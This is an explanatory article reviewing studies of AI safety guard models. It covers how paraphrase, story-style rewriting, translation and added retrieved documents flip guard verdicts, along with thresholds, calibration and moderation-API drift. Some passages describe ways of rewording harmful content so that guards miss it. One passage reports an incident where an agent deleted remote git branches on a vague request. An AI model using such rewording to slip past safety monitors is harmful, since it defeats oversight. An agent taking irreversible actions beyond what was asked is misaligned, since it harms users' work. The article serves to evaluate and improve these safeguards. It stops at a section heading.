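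In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian 3.1, each in a smaller and a larger version. They had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, reply to prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for hate speech research, and then paraphrase each reply. The same model checked the paraphrases and discarded those it judged to differ in meaning from the original.

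In this study, the guards scored every version from 0 to 1 for the probability that the reply is safe, so a score below 0.5 counts as a violation. Pinneri and Louizos grouped the replies by the original version's score and counted a reply as flipped if at least one paraphrase scored on the other side of 0.5 from the original.

| Guard | First scored unsafe (up to 0.25) | Uncertain (0.25 to 0.75) | First scored safe (0.75 and above) |
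|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Rewording led Llama Guard 3 8B to reverse its verdict on half of the replies it had confidently scored as unsafe, but on only one in 400 of those it had confidently scored as safe. Reversals are unsurprising for replies with scores in the middle, where a small change can cross the 0.5 threshold. For replies in the unsafe group, the score had to at least double to reach that threshold.

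These rates look higher than they would for a single rewording, because a reply counts as flipped if any one of its paraphrases changes the verdict. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of flipping the verdict, 5% of replies would flip with one paraphrase, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. Real paraphrases of one reply are not independent, so a rate of 50% with ten paraphrases could mean that the average paraphrase flips the verdict anywhere from 5% to 50% of the time.

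The unsafe groups were also small. The paper doesn't give group sizes, but it repeats the analysis with all replies split at 0.5. In that version, Llama Guard 3 8B flipped on 59.09% of the replies it had first scored as unsafe, which is 13 out of 22 or a multiple such as 26 out of 44. The other five guards' rates also match simple fractions, with denominators from 11 to 59. That would be unlikely if the groups held thousands of replies, so each probably held a few dozen. The safe groups were far larger, since a rate of 0.06% requires at least about 1,500 replies.

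Pinneri and Louizos summarise each guard by averaging its three rates with equal weight, which gives 44.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B. Very few replies were in the groups with high rates, so the share of all replies that flipped must have been much lower. If the guard scored 22 of 2,000 replies below 0.5, then 13 of those and about 11 of the rest flipped, an overall rate of 1.2%. This figure is more relevant to a service that mostly handles acceptable text, while the 50% matters more to someone who wants to know how stable the guard's "unsafe" verdicts are.

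### Whether the paraphrases keep the meaning

The paper opens with two refusals that it treats as equivalent. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41. The pair shows that the guard made an error, since both refusals are safe replies. It is weaker evidence that the guard reacts to phrasing alone, because the word "unsafe" in the second refusal adds information about the request, while the first gives no reason for refusing.

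Refusals that the researchers wrote and checked by hand give better evidence. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" an average score of 0.976 over many prompts, close to the original refusal's 0.999. But on at least one prompt, the two scores differed by 0.988. The guard therefore rated a harmless change of subject as safe on almost every prompt and as a clear violation on at least one.

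The automatic paraphrases are less reliable. In one of the paper's examples, "Don't let anyone in" becomes "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. A higher score is reasonable because the paraphrase excludes only people without permission, rather than everybody, and reads like security advice.

Pinneri and Louizos tested their filter on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the researchers' standard for equivalence. Its precision on real paraphrases is probably higher, because only about a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent. With the same error rates, precision would be about 96% if 80% of the pairs were equivalent. Even then, assuming independent errors, 36% of replies with ten accepted paraphrases would have at least one that changed the meaning, which is enough to produce a flip.

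### Training a guard to score paraphrases alike

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to be more consistent. The method needs no human labels, because it uses the guard's own scores as the starting point:

1. The guard scores every paraphrase in a set.
2. A rule turns these scores into one target for the whole set.
3. Training adjusts a small number of added parameters to reduce the average distance between each paraphrase's score and the target.

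The simplest training target is the mean. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.95 and 0.98. The guard classifies three of them as unsafe, but the mean is 0.60, so training would teach it to classify all five as safe. The median, 0.40, would preserve the majority classification of unsafe.

The researchers' preferred target depends on which way the scores are skewed. They first convert each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1. Then they compute Bowley's skewness from the quartiles *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and *Q*₃:

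skewness = (*Q*₁ + *Q*₃ − 2*Q*₂) / (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁)

In the example this is about 0.88, which means that a few high scores stretch the distribution upwards, so the rule takes the 25th percentile, 0.35, as the target. If a few low scores stretch the distribution downwards, the rule takes the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it takes the 40th.

Training on the mean made the guards very consistent, but largely by pushing scores towards "safe". Afterwards, some guards no longer scored any replies as confidently unsafe, and accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human labels, fell slightly. High outliers, as in the example, can cause this drift, but averaging does not inherently favour either direction. The mirror image of that set (0.02, 0.05, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70) has a mean of 0.40, which would push scores towards "unsafe". The mix of replies probably contributed too. Training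 for consistency alone rewards a guard for giving every reply the same score, and because almost all replies began with high scores, a high score for every reply fits most targets.

The preferred rule, which the researchers call conservative, isn't always cautious. Its target in the mirrored set is 0.65, so training the guard toward it makes the guard disregard the two versions that had looked dangerous.

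With this rule, the average of the three flip rates across all six guards fell from 36.1% to 14.9%. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 80.8% to 82.9% for Granite Guardian 8B, and barely changed for Granite Guardian 2B. The training improved calibration for four guards but worsened it for both versions of Granite Guardian.

The split at 0.5 gives a less favourable picture of the flip rates.

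| Guard | First scored unsafe, before and after training | First scored safe, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.54% → 1.59% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.29% → 2.90% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.48% → 2.33% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.28% → 3.63% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.09% → 1.78% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.84% → 3.56% |

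After training, flips became more common for five of the six guards among replies first scored as safe, which were the great majority. In the earlier example of 2,000 replies, with 22 scored as unsafe both before and after training, Llama Guard 3 8B would go from about 24 to about 42 flips. The same calculation gives an increase for every guard except Granite Guardian 2B. This is only an estimate without the real group sizes, but the reported reduction in flips may well be an increase when every reply counts equally.

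Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Most flip rates fell, but four of the 18 rose. Three of these were for replies first scored as confidently safe, where the rate rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard 3 8B, from 13.3% to 17.0% for its 1B version, and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian 8B. These guards had learned to treat familiar kinds of paraphrase alike, but this only partly carried over to unfamiliar ones.

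### Apologetic, long and literary replies

One chatbot may apologise more than another or write longer answers, and such differences in style are common enough to affect comparisons between chatbots. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, measured these effects on 11 LLM judges from 2024. Each judge saw two replies to the same prompt and chose the safer one or declared a tie.

In the first test, one reply was either a copy of the other with an apology added at the start or a longer rewording of it, so the correct answer was a tie. The score is the share of comparisons the altered reply won minus the share it lost. The second test, which was closer to normal use, compared replies from two different models. The researchers altered all the replies from one model and measured how much its overall win rate changed.

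| Judge | Apology, same reply | Apology, shift in win rate | Longer, same reply | Longer, shift in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −25 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −14 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −12 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +8 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | +8 | −1 |

The 97 for GPT-4 Turbo is not comparable to a flip rate, because even a tiny preference can decide every comparison when two replies are otherwise identical. The 15-point shift between real models is a better guide, and it is far larger than chance variation, since rerunning GPT-4 Turbo changed its win rates by only 0.5 points. The apology also changed more than the tone, since the researchers' example apologises, says the chatbot cannot respond, and then gives the full answer. Most judges apparently gave some credit for the stated refusal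 even though the chatbot had answered.

Length mattered much less. No judge's win rate moved by more than about two points, and several judges slightly preferred the shorter version. Earlier studies found that judges favour long answers, but the longer answers in those studies could also contain more information.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tests guards on one reply at a time, which is how they usually work. A language model rewrote 100 chatbot replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as a story. In a human check, labels for the new versions matched the original labels in at least 99% of cases, which makes this a cleaner test of meaning than Qwen's filter.

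Bullet points slightly improved accuracy for all four guards. The story style had the largest effect. Misses among the 50 harmful replies rose from 6 to 18 for a guard from the HarmBench project, from 25 to 35 for ShieldGemma, and from 1 to 6 for WildGuard. False blocks fell for the same three guards, so they became more lenient overall. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter, with three more false blocks and one fewer miss.

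These are net changes, so they give only the minimum number of changed verdicts. The HarmBench guard had 12 more misses and 4 fewer false blocks, so at least 16 of its 100 verdicts changed. WildGuard's five additional misses could be partly chance, because there were only 50 replies of each kind.

### The same text with documents around it

The material around the judged text can also change while the text itself stays the same. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a guard may check the user's question together with the retrieved documents, and harmless documents could change its verdict on the question.

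*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open general models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, using the same guard prompt. The researchers added five related Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions. Eight language models answered the expanded questions, producing 54,179 replies. The researchers then compared each guard's verdicts with and without the passages. When the guards judged replies, the reply stayed the same, and the passages were added only to the question shown beside it.

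The flip rate averaged 10.9% on questions (range 3% to 24%) and 8.4% on replies (range 5% to 15%). These rates are not adjusted for jitter, so some of the flips may be due to chance. Adding one document caused most of the effect, and adding more made little difference. Randomly chosen documents also caused flips, although usually fewer than related ones.

On average, 72% of the flips on harmful questions turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 was the extreme case, flipping on 24% of the questions, and about nine in ten of those flips were new misses. A high share of flips from right to wrong is partly expected, because an accurate guard starts with more correct verdicts than wrong ones. If flips were random, a guard that was right on 80% of items would go from right to wrong in 80% of its flips.

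A second test used 1,569 harmless questions that sound dangerous. The documents flipped the guards' verdicts on about 14% of these. Of those flips, 33% went from "safe" to "unsafe" and were errors, while the other 67% corrected false blocks. In both tests, about seven flips in ten went towards "safe", which created errors on harmful questions and corrected them on harmless ones. She and colleagues suggest that the guards may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content.

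The pattern is different for replies. The researchers checked 200 flips by hand and found that 63.5% were errors. Because 46.5% of the flips went from safe to unsafe, at least 20 of the 200 must have been new false blocks and at least 34 must have been new misses. On replies to harmful questions, a third of Llama Guard 3's flips were errors, compared with 80% of Llama Guard 4's.

Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced flips on replies for all five guards and on questions for three. But for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips on questions were errors. More reasoning lowered gpt-oss-120B's flip rate by only 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on replies. A developer can avoid the problem for questions by sending the guard the user's question before the search system adds anything to it.

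### Rewording the request behind an agent's action

A guard that checks an agent's actions usually also sees what the user asked for. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, reworded only this request and left the action unchanged. They used 1,220 recorded steps from agents carrying out 58 requests in areas such as banking and travel. They tested 19 guards, most of them general language models given a guard prompt.

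Each request had six English rewordings, including terse, casual and misspelled versions. As a control, the researchers also changed only the spacing, then subtracted the flips this caused from the flips under each rewording. This correction is similar to the excess flip rate, but it removes the effect of trivial input changes as well as chance.

After the correction, no general model changed its verdict on more than 1.4% of steps under any English rewording. The four guards built specifically for agents averaged between 1.3% and 3.5%. Translating the request had a larger effect on every guard that reacted at all. The most sensitive guard, ShieldAgent, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili.

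These rates are much lower than those of Pinneri and Louizos, but the two studies measure different things. Demirkiran and Ernstberger counted each rewording separately and reworded text that was background to the decision, whereas Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text being judged. A guard may also be stable because it makes little use of the request. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest guard in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study, returned the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons when they removed the request, so its stability under rewording is not evidence that it recognises two phrasings as equivalent.

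## Where the threshold is set

Two guard models can score an item almost identically and still classify it differently because their thresholds differ. For an LLM judge, a stricter or more lenient policy text has a similar effect. Changing a threshold requires no retraining, so this kind of disagreement is easy to remove once a developer has identified it.

Suppose three guards score five messages under the rule "block threats".

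| Message | Guard A | Guard B | Guard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I will burn your house down." | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| "Watch your back." | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| "You'll regret this." | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| "I could kill you for eating my lunch." | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| "See you tomorrow." | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Guards A and B rank the five messages in the same order. Guard A blocks the top four because its threshold is 0.5, while Guard B, with a threshold of 0.7, blocks only the top two. They therefore disagree on "You'll regret this" and the joke about lunch. Lowering Guard B's threshold to 0.4 would make all their verdicts match.

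Guard C ranks the joke second and "Watch your back" fourth. No threshold makes C reproduce B's original verdicts, because any threshold low enough to block "Watch your back" also blocks the two messages that B allows. The closest match is a threshold that blocks only the first message, which leaves one conflict. Removing that conflict would require retraining C or clarifying in the policy how to treat jokes and veiled threats.

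Some measures assess how well a model ranks items without using a threshold. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category of harm. This area summarises precision across all levels of recall. A high value means the model mostly scores violations above acceptable items, but it doesn't show where a developer should set the threshold.

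### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard, which Harsh and colleagues tested as Qwen Guard, has two boundaries instead of one. It labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Content is "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on context or if different applications would judge it differently. The developer counts this label as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

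Few examples in the training data had this label, so the researchers created more:

1. They split the training data into two halves.
2. On one half, they trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made one model strict and the other loose.
3. Both models labelled the other half, and any item on which they conflicted became "controversial".
4. The researchers then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

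A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then helped correct labelling errors. The report is inconsistent about which proportion of safe examples makes a model strict. In a preliminary experiment, doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive, but in the description of the procedure, the strict model gets the extra safe examples. Either way, the label marks items whose verdict depends on the training mix, which are not necessarily items on which people disagree.

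The table shows how the choice of mode changes the 8B version's F1 on several prompt collections. RTP-LX is a multilingual collection of toxic prompts.

| Collection | Strict: controversial = unsafe | Loose: controversial = safe |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| RTP-LX, English | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| RTP-LX, Arabic | 88.4 | 43.5 |

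Switching from strict to loose lowers the score by 15.4 points on Aegis and raises it by 12.5 on OpenAI Moderation, although the model and its three labels stay the same. The people who labelled Aegis evidently set a lower threshold for unsafe content than those who labelled OpenAI Moderation. Other guards show the same mismatch. WildGuard scores 89.4 on Aegis and 72.1 on OpenAI Moderation, while the 9B version of ShieldGemma scores 70.3 and 82.1. A developer choosing between these two guards by score would pick WildGuard on Aegis and ShieldGemma on OpenAI Moderation.

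Loose mode performs much worse in Arabic than in English, which suggests that far more of the toxic Arabic prompts received the middle label. A company that chose loose mode after testing only in English could miss many more toxic prompts in other languages.

The mode matters less for replies. The 8B version's scores in the two modes differ by less than two points on six of seven English collections and by 6.3 on the seventh. The Qwen Team suggests that dataset authors differ more about prompts because some would allow a doubtful prompt and rely on the chatbot to answer safely, while others would block it.

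To test whether the middle label helps, the researchers also trained a 4B version without it. This version scored 86.1 on Aegis and 70.2 on OpenAI Moderation. The version with the label scored 90.9 on Aegis in strict mode and 80.2 on OpenAI Moderation in loose mode. Across 14 English collections, the three-label version's better mode beat the two-label version on nine, tied on two and lost on three. This comparison favors the three-label version because it uses the better of two scores on each collection. A two-label guard with an adjustable threshold might gain as much, but the researchers did not test one.

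The same advantage affects the comparison with other guards. The 8B version of Qwen3Guard has a reported average of 90.0 on English prompts, calculated using the better mode for each collection. With one mode throughout, its average is 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, which has only one score per collection. On English replies, Qwen3Guard leads the other guards in either mode.

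### Scores as probabilities

A threshold is easiest to choose when the scores are real probabilities. Suppose a miss is ten times as harmful as a false block, and a guard gives an item a probability *p* of being a violation. Allowing the item has an expected harm of 10*p*, and blocking it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Blocking is less harmful when *p* is above 1/11, so the threshold should be about 0.09. If both errors were equally harmful, it should be 0.5.

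This calculation works only if the guard is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Confidence here means confidence in the chosen label, so a violation score of 0.1 is a "safe" verdict with 90% confidence.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weight it by the bin's share of the verdicts:

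ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For example, a guard gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 64 are correct, and 20 with 60% confidence, of which 12 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 0 = 12%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 datasets. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% (WildGuard) to 28.5% (the first Llama Guard) on prompts, and from 11.4% to 28.0% on replies. The researchers consider an ECE above 10% poor. Several guards, including Llama Guard 3, gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence but were wrong more often than that confidence implies.

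ECE varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. WildGuard's ECE was 5.0% on one collection of prompts and 33.8% on OpenAI Moderation. Part of that 33.8% may come from a difference in policy, because ECE counts a verdict as wrong whenever it conflicts with the dataset's label. If the labels are more permissive than the guard's definition, the guard will look overconfident when it confidently applies that definition.

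Liu and colleagues also gave the guards a single space as a prompt. Llama Guard 3 assigned it a 90.5% probability of being safe, but Aegis-Guard-Defensive assigned it only 29.4% and would have blocked it at a threshold of 0.5. For the one-word prompt "unsafe", Llama Guard 3's probability fell to 53.1%. The scores therefore include a bias towards one label that is unrelated to the content.

Contextual calibration corrects a guard's confidence by dividing each label's probability by the probability the guard gives that label for an empty input. It lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six guards, by less than three points each, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. Temperature scaling instead divides the log-odds by a constant *T* chosen on labelled examples. With *T* = 3, log-odds of 3 become 1, and the confidence falls from 95% to 73%. Temperature scaling lowered the average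 ECE on replies for eight of nine guards, by at most 3.3 points.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores or a verdict at a threshold of 0.5, but it can change verdicts at any other threshold. An item that scores 0.95 would be a violation at a threshold of 0.8, but not after scaling lowers its score to 0.73. A developer who recalibrates a guard therefore has to convert the threshold too.

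### Direction of errors, calibration and ranking

A well-calibrated guard can still make many errors. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) examined the direction of errors, calibration and the ranking of errors on the same items. Its benchmark combines seven safety datasets with about 200 items each, roughly half of them harmful. Hu tested six general language models and four guards, with three more models for reference.

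Two of the general models made opposite kinds of errors. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Despite having the most misses, OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking (12.7%), and Llama had the highest (36.8%).

Hu measured how well a model's confidence separates its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. This matters when a company sends uncertain items to human reviewers. If people reviewed the half with the lowest confidence, the error rate on the other half would be 8.4% for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 17.3% on all items. For OLMo it would be 24.7%, compared with 32.2%. Many of OLMo's wrong verdicts have high confidence, so reviewers would not see them.

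Temperature scaling reduced the general models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Liu and colleagues found much smaller gains, possibly because they chose *T* on one dataset and applied it to the others, while Hu chose it on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half. A company would probably need labelled examples from its own traffic to get a comparable improvement.

The four guards made far fewer false blocks than the general models. These results leave out one dataset, about everyday morality, because it lies outside what the guards are meant to detect.

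| System | False blocks | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the datasets. Llama Guard 3 missed about seven harmful items for every harmless one it blocked, and ShieldGemma missed about thirteen. A lower threshold would reduce these misses but block more harmless items, and it may not help where a model has no policy for a category of harm. ShieldGemma, which has four policies, missed most of the harmful items in the dataset with the broadest range of harms.

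The direction of a model's errors also depends on the prompt. The general models answered (A) to flag an item and (B) to allow it. When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo's misses on the morality dataset fell from 80% to 2% and its false blocks rose from 3% to 73%. Rewording the instruction preserved the direction of errors in 11 of 12 tests. Even when the direction stayed the same, the rates sometimes changed greatly. On one dataset, for example, Llama's false blocks fell from 97% to 49%. A threshold chosen with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

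To choose between models, Hu combines their error rates into an expected cost:

cost = (1 − π) × false-block rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of harmful items and λ is the weight of a miss relative to a false block. With 5% harmful items and equal weights, the average loss per item is 0.12 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen2.5 32B. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false block, the losses are 0.36 and 0.22, so Qwen becomes the better choice. But with equal weights, a guard that allowed everything would have a loss of only 0.05, lower than either model's. The comparison also keeps each model at its default threshold, although changing the threshold might reduce the loss more than changing the model.

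### Fixed thresholds and tuned thresholds

Many researchers compare guards using a threshold of 0.5 for all of them, which can mislead. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, reports that the F1 of Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 and declined above it, while that of Gemma 3 27B, a general model, barely changed. A comparison at 0.5 therefore favours Gemma.

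Choosing the best threshold for each dataset can make the same score a violation on one dataset and acceptable on another. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), the thresholds with the highest F1 for one type of small classifier were 0.33, 0.38 and 0.15 on three datasets, so a score of 0.35 would be a violation on the first and third but acceptable on the second. Finding such thresholds also requires labelled examples from each source, which developers often lack for new traffic.

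F1 at a threshold of 0.5 measures how a guard performs at a conventional default, while F1 at the best threshold measures how well it could perform after tuning. On the same items, the tuned F1 is never lower than the F1 at 0.5, and the gap differs between guards. A guard with a published F1 of 0.80 at 0.5 could therefore still outperform one with a published F1 of 0.84 after tuning if both were scored the same way, whichever method was used.

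*Benchmarks & Model Cards*, part of Mozilla.ai's documentation for a library of guards, states that two scores are comparable only if they share a dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software. The library's software enforces this rule by never comparing F1 scores at tuned thresholds with F1 scores at a threshold of 0.5.

Tuning the threshold also depends on suitable data. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) uses 0.5 for every model because its development data contains no harmless items. With no harmless items to block by mistake, lowering the threshold can only improve the results, so tuning would push it towards zero.

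The threshold also depends on the goal of the tuning. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) derives two thresholds from the same scores. The "optimal" threshold maximises the sum of recall and the share of harmless items that the guard allows. The "pessimistic" threshold equals the lowest score of any known harmful item, so that the guard misses none of them. A single mislabelled item can ruin the pessimistic threshold. If someone had labelled "See you tomorrow" as a threat, Guard A's threshold would fall to 0.03 and the guard would block all five messages.

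Comparing guards' misses at the same false-block rate is fairer. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security filter, selects the threshold with the highest F1 among those that keep false blocks at or below 1%, and applies it to every dataset. The limit is based on operators' reports that users start to ignore or bypass a filter above roughly that rate. The evaluation also recalculates the threshold for each data source and reports how much the results vary, which shows whether one threshold suits them all.

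Scoring methods set to the same false-block limit can still have different false-block rates on new data. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set two scoring methods to a 10% false-block limit on training data. On the test data, one method's false-block rate was 0.86 percentage points higher than the other's.

### Moderation services and changing scores

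Commercial services leave some of these decisions to their customers. OpenAI's moderation guide describes a "flagged" field for a first decision and a score from 0 to 1 for each category. The guide gives no cut-off for "flagged", so Fasching and Lelkes had to infer one. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes a coarser system. Its classifiers assign one of four severity levels (safe, low, medium or high) in each of four categories. The default threshold is medium, so content rated low passes, and raising the threshold to high would let medium content pass too. Administrators choose among levels that Microsoft has defined, so they don't have to interpret a number.

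A numerical threshold can become outdated when the provider changes the model. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI said that its scores now reflected the probability of a violation more accurately and would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". OpenAI still warns in its current guide that policies based on these scores may need recalibration, because it plans to keep upgrading the model.

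The best-documented case of scores changing over time is Perspective API, the toxicity scorer from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the roughly 99,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which were first scored before September 2020. At the same cut-off of 0.5, the number of prompts classed as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% reduction, but its counts give 46%.

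After the API update, only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic, while about 10,000 moved the other way. For anyone who kept the cut-off at 0.5, the update had almost the same effect as raising the threshold. Benchmarks that reuse these labels, such as the one by Harsh and colleagues, also depend on which version of the API produced the labels.

The change also affected HELM, a public benchmark that used Perspective API to measure how often 37 language models produced toxic text. Its maintainers had scored the models at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the existing texts with one version of the API, the toxicity rate changed for 13 models and the rank for 24. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place. The scores of recently added models did not change, so much of the change in rank came from comparing old scores with new ones.

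Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They criticise Jigsaw for retraining the model without letting users stay on an earlier version, and researchers for choosing thresholds study by study, often without reporting them. They also point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.8 really meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that dataset. On a forum where 2% of comments are toxic, the same score would mean a chance of only about 7.5%:

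0.8 × 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) = 0.075

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A company can do the same with labelled examples from its own traffic after every update to its guard. If the scores have moved, a new threshold can restore all the old verdicts only if the examples still rank in the same order. Retraining for an unrelated purpose is also a reason to check, since the paraphrase training that Pinneri and Louizos tested worsened calibration in two of six guards.

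Users of Perspective API will soon need a new threshold. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on 31 December 2026 and Jigsaw will not help customers migrate directly to another one. A publisher that hides comments scoring above 0.7 cannot assume that 0.7 will mean the same on a replacement. Before the shutdown, the publisher can score a sample of old comments with both services and look for the threshold on the replacement that best reproduces its past decisions.

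## Deciding whether a command is dangerous

A safety term is harder for a guard model to apply to an agent's actions than to text. Most of what makes a threat or an insult harmful is in its wording, although the author's identity sometimes matters, as it does with reclaimed slurs. The wording of a command is a much poorer guide to whether it is dangerous. For example, `rm -rf build/` looks the same whether it deletes old compiler output or a month of work.

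### Facts that are not in the command

A programmer who knew the circumstances would judge this deletion differently in each of the following cases.

| Circumstance | Sensible verdict | Where a guard could find this out |
|---|---|---|
| The folder holds only compiler output | Allow | A listing of the folder |
| The folder also holds the only copy of some test results | Block | A listing of the folder and the backups |
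| The agent has strayed into a colleague's project | Block | The current directory |
| The user asked for a clean rebuild | Allow | The conversation |
| The user wanted to keep the last build for comparison | Block | The conversation |

Mistakes are also harder to correct. A moderator can remove a harmful post that a guard has missed, but a deleted folder is gone unless someone has a copy. Anthropic graded the harm in real coding sessions on a scale where 0 is a fully reversible change to local files and 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a production database. It used a second scale to record how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

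In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent began deleting branches on the remote server. Anthropic wants its classifier to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The same deletion would have been fine if the user had named the remote branches.

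No guard receives all of these facts. CARE gets the command and enough information about the file system to determine which folder the command affects, but it doesn't get the user's request, so it cannot determine whether anyone asked for a rebuild. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the output of earlier commands, so it cannot determine what was in the folder. Anthropic has since started giving the classifier the repository's git status, a summary of uncommitted changes, before a command that could discard them. This would rarely help with a build folder, because developers usually configure git to ignore it.

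In many cases, the location a command acts on is enough to decide whether it is dangerous. *CARE* scores the paths that a command touches, assigning 0.10 for reading a system folder, 0.70 for writing to one, and 0 for anything inside the project. In a version of the system that never consults an LLM judge, removing this score raised misses from 53 to 104 of 220 dangerous commands, while false blocks barely changed.

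Still, a guard can take account of location and return the same verdict. CARE adds up four scores, with a weight of 0.3 each for the type of command, the path and any known attack pattern, and 0.1 for the command's structure. In a published example, deleting everything in the system's log folder scores 0.95, 1 and 1 on the first three, which add 0.885 to the total. Suppose `rm -rf build/` also scored 0.95 for its type, but scored 0 for its path and matched no pattern. Its total would be 0.285, which is below the 0.35 that triggers an immediate denial but high enough for a warning. CARE would still deny it, because a separate rule denies warned commands of a high-risk type.

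The user's permission is harder to assess than the location. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested this with 123 pairs of identical actions. In each pair, the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted text returned by a tool in the other. Only the user could authorise anything, so a good judge should give the second version a higher risk score. A judge with 0.5 billion parameters gave both versions the same score in all 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in 108 pairs and scored the unauthorised version higher in the other 15. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored the unauthorised version higher in 116. Any difference counted, however small, so the largest judge's result does not show that its verdicts would have changed at a given threshold.

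### The same commands under three questions

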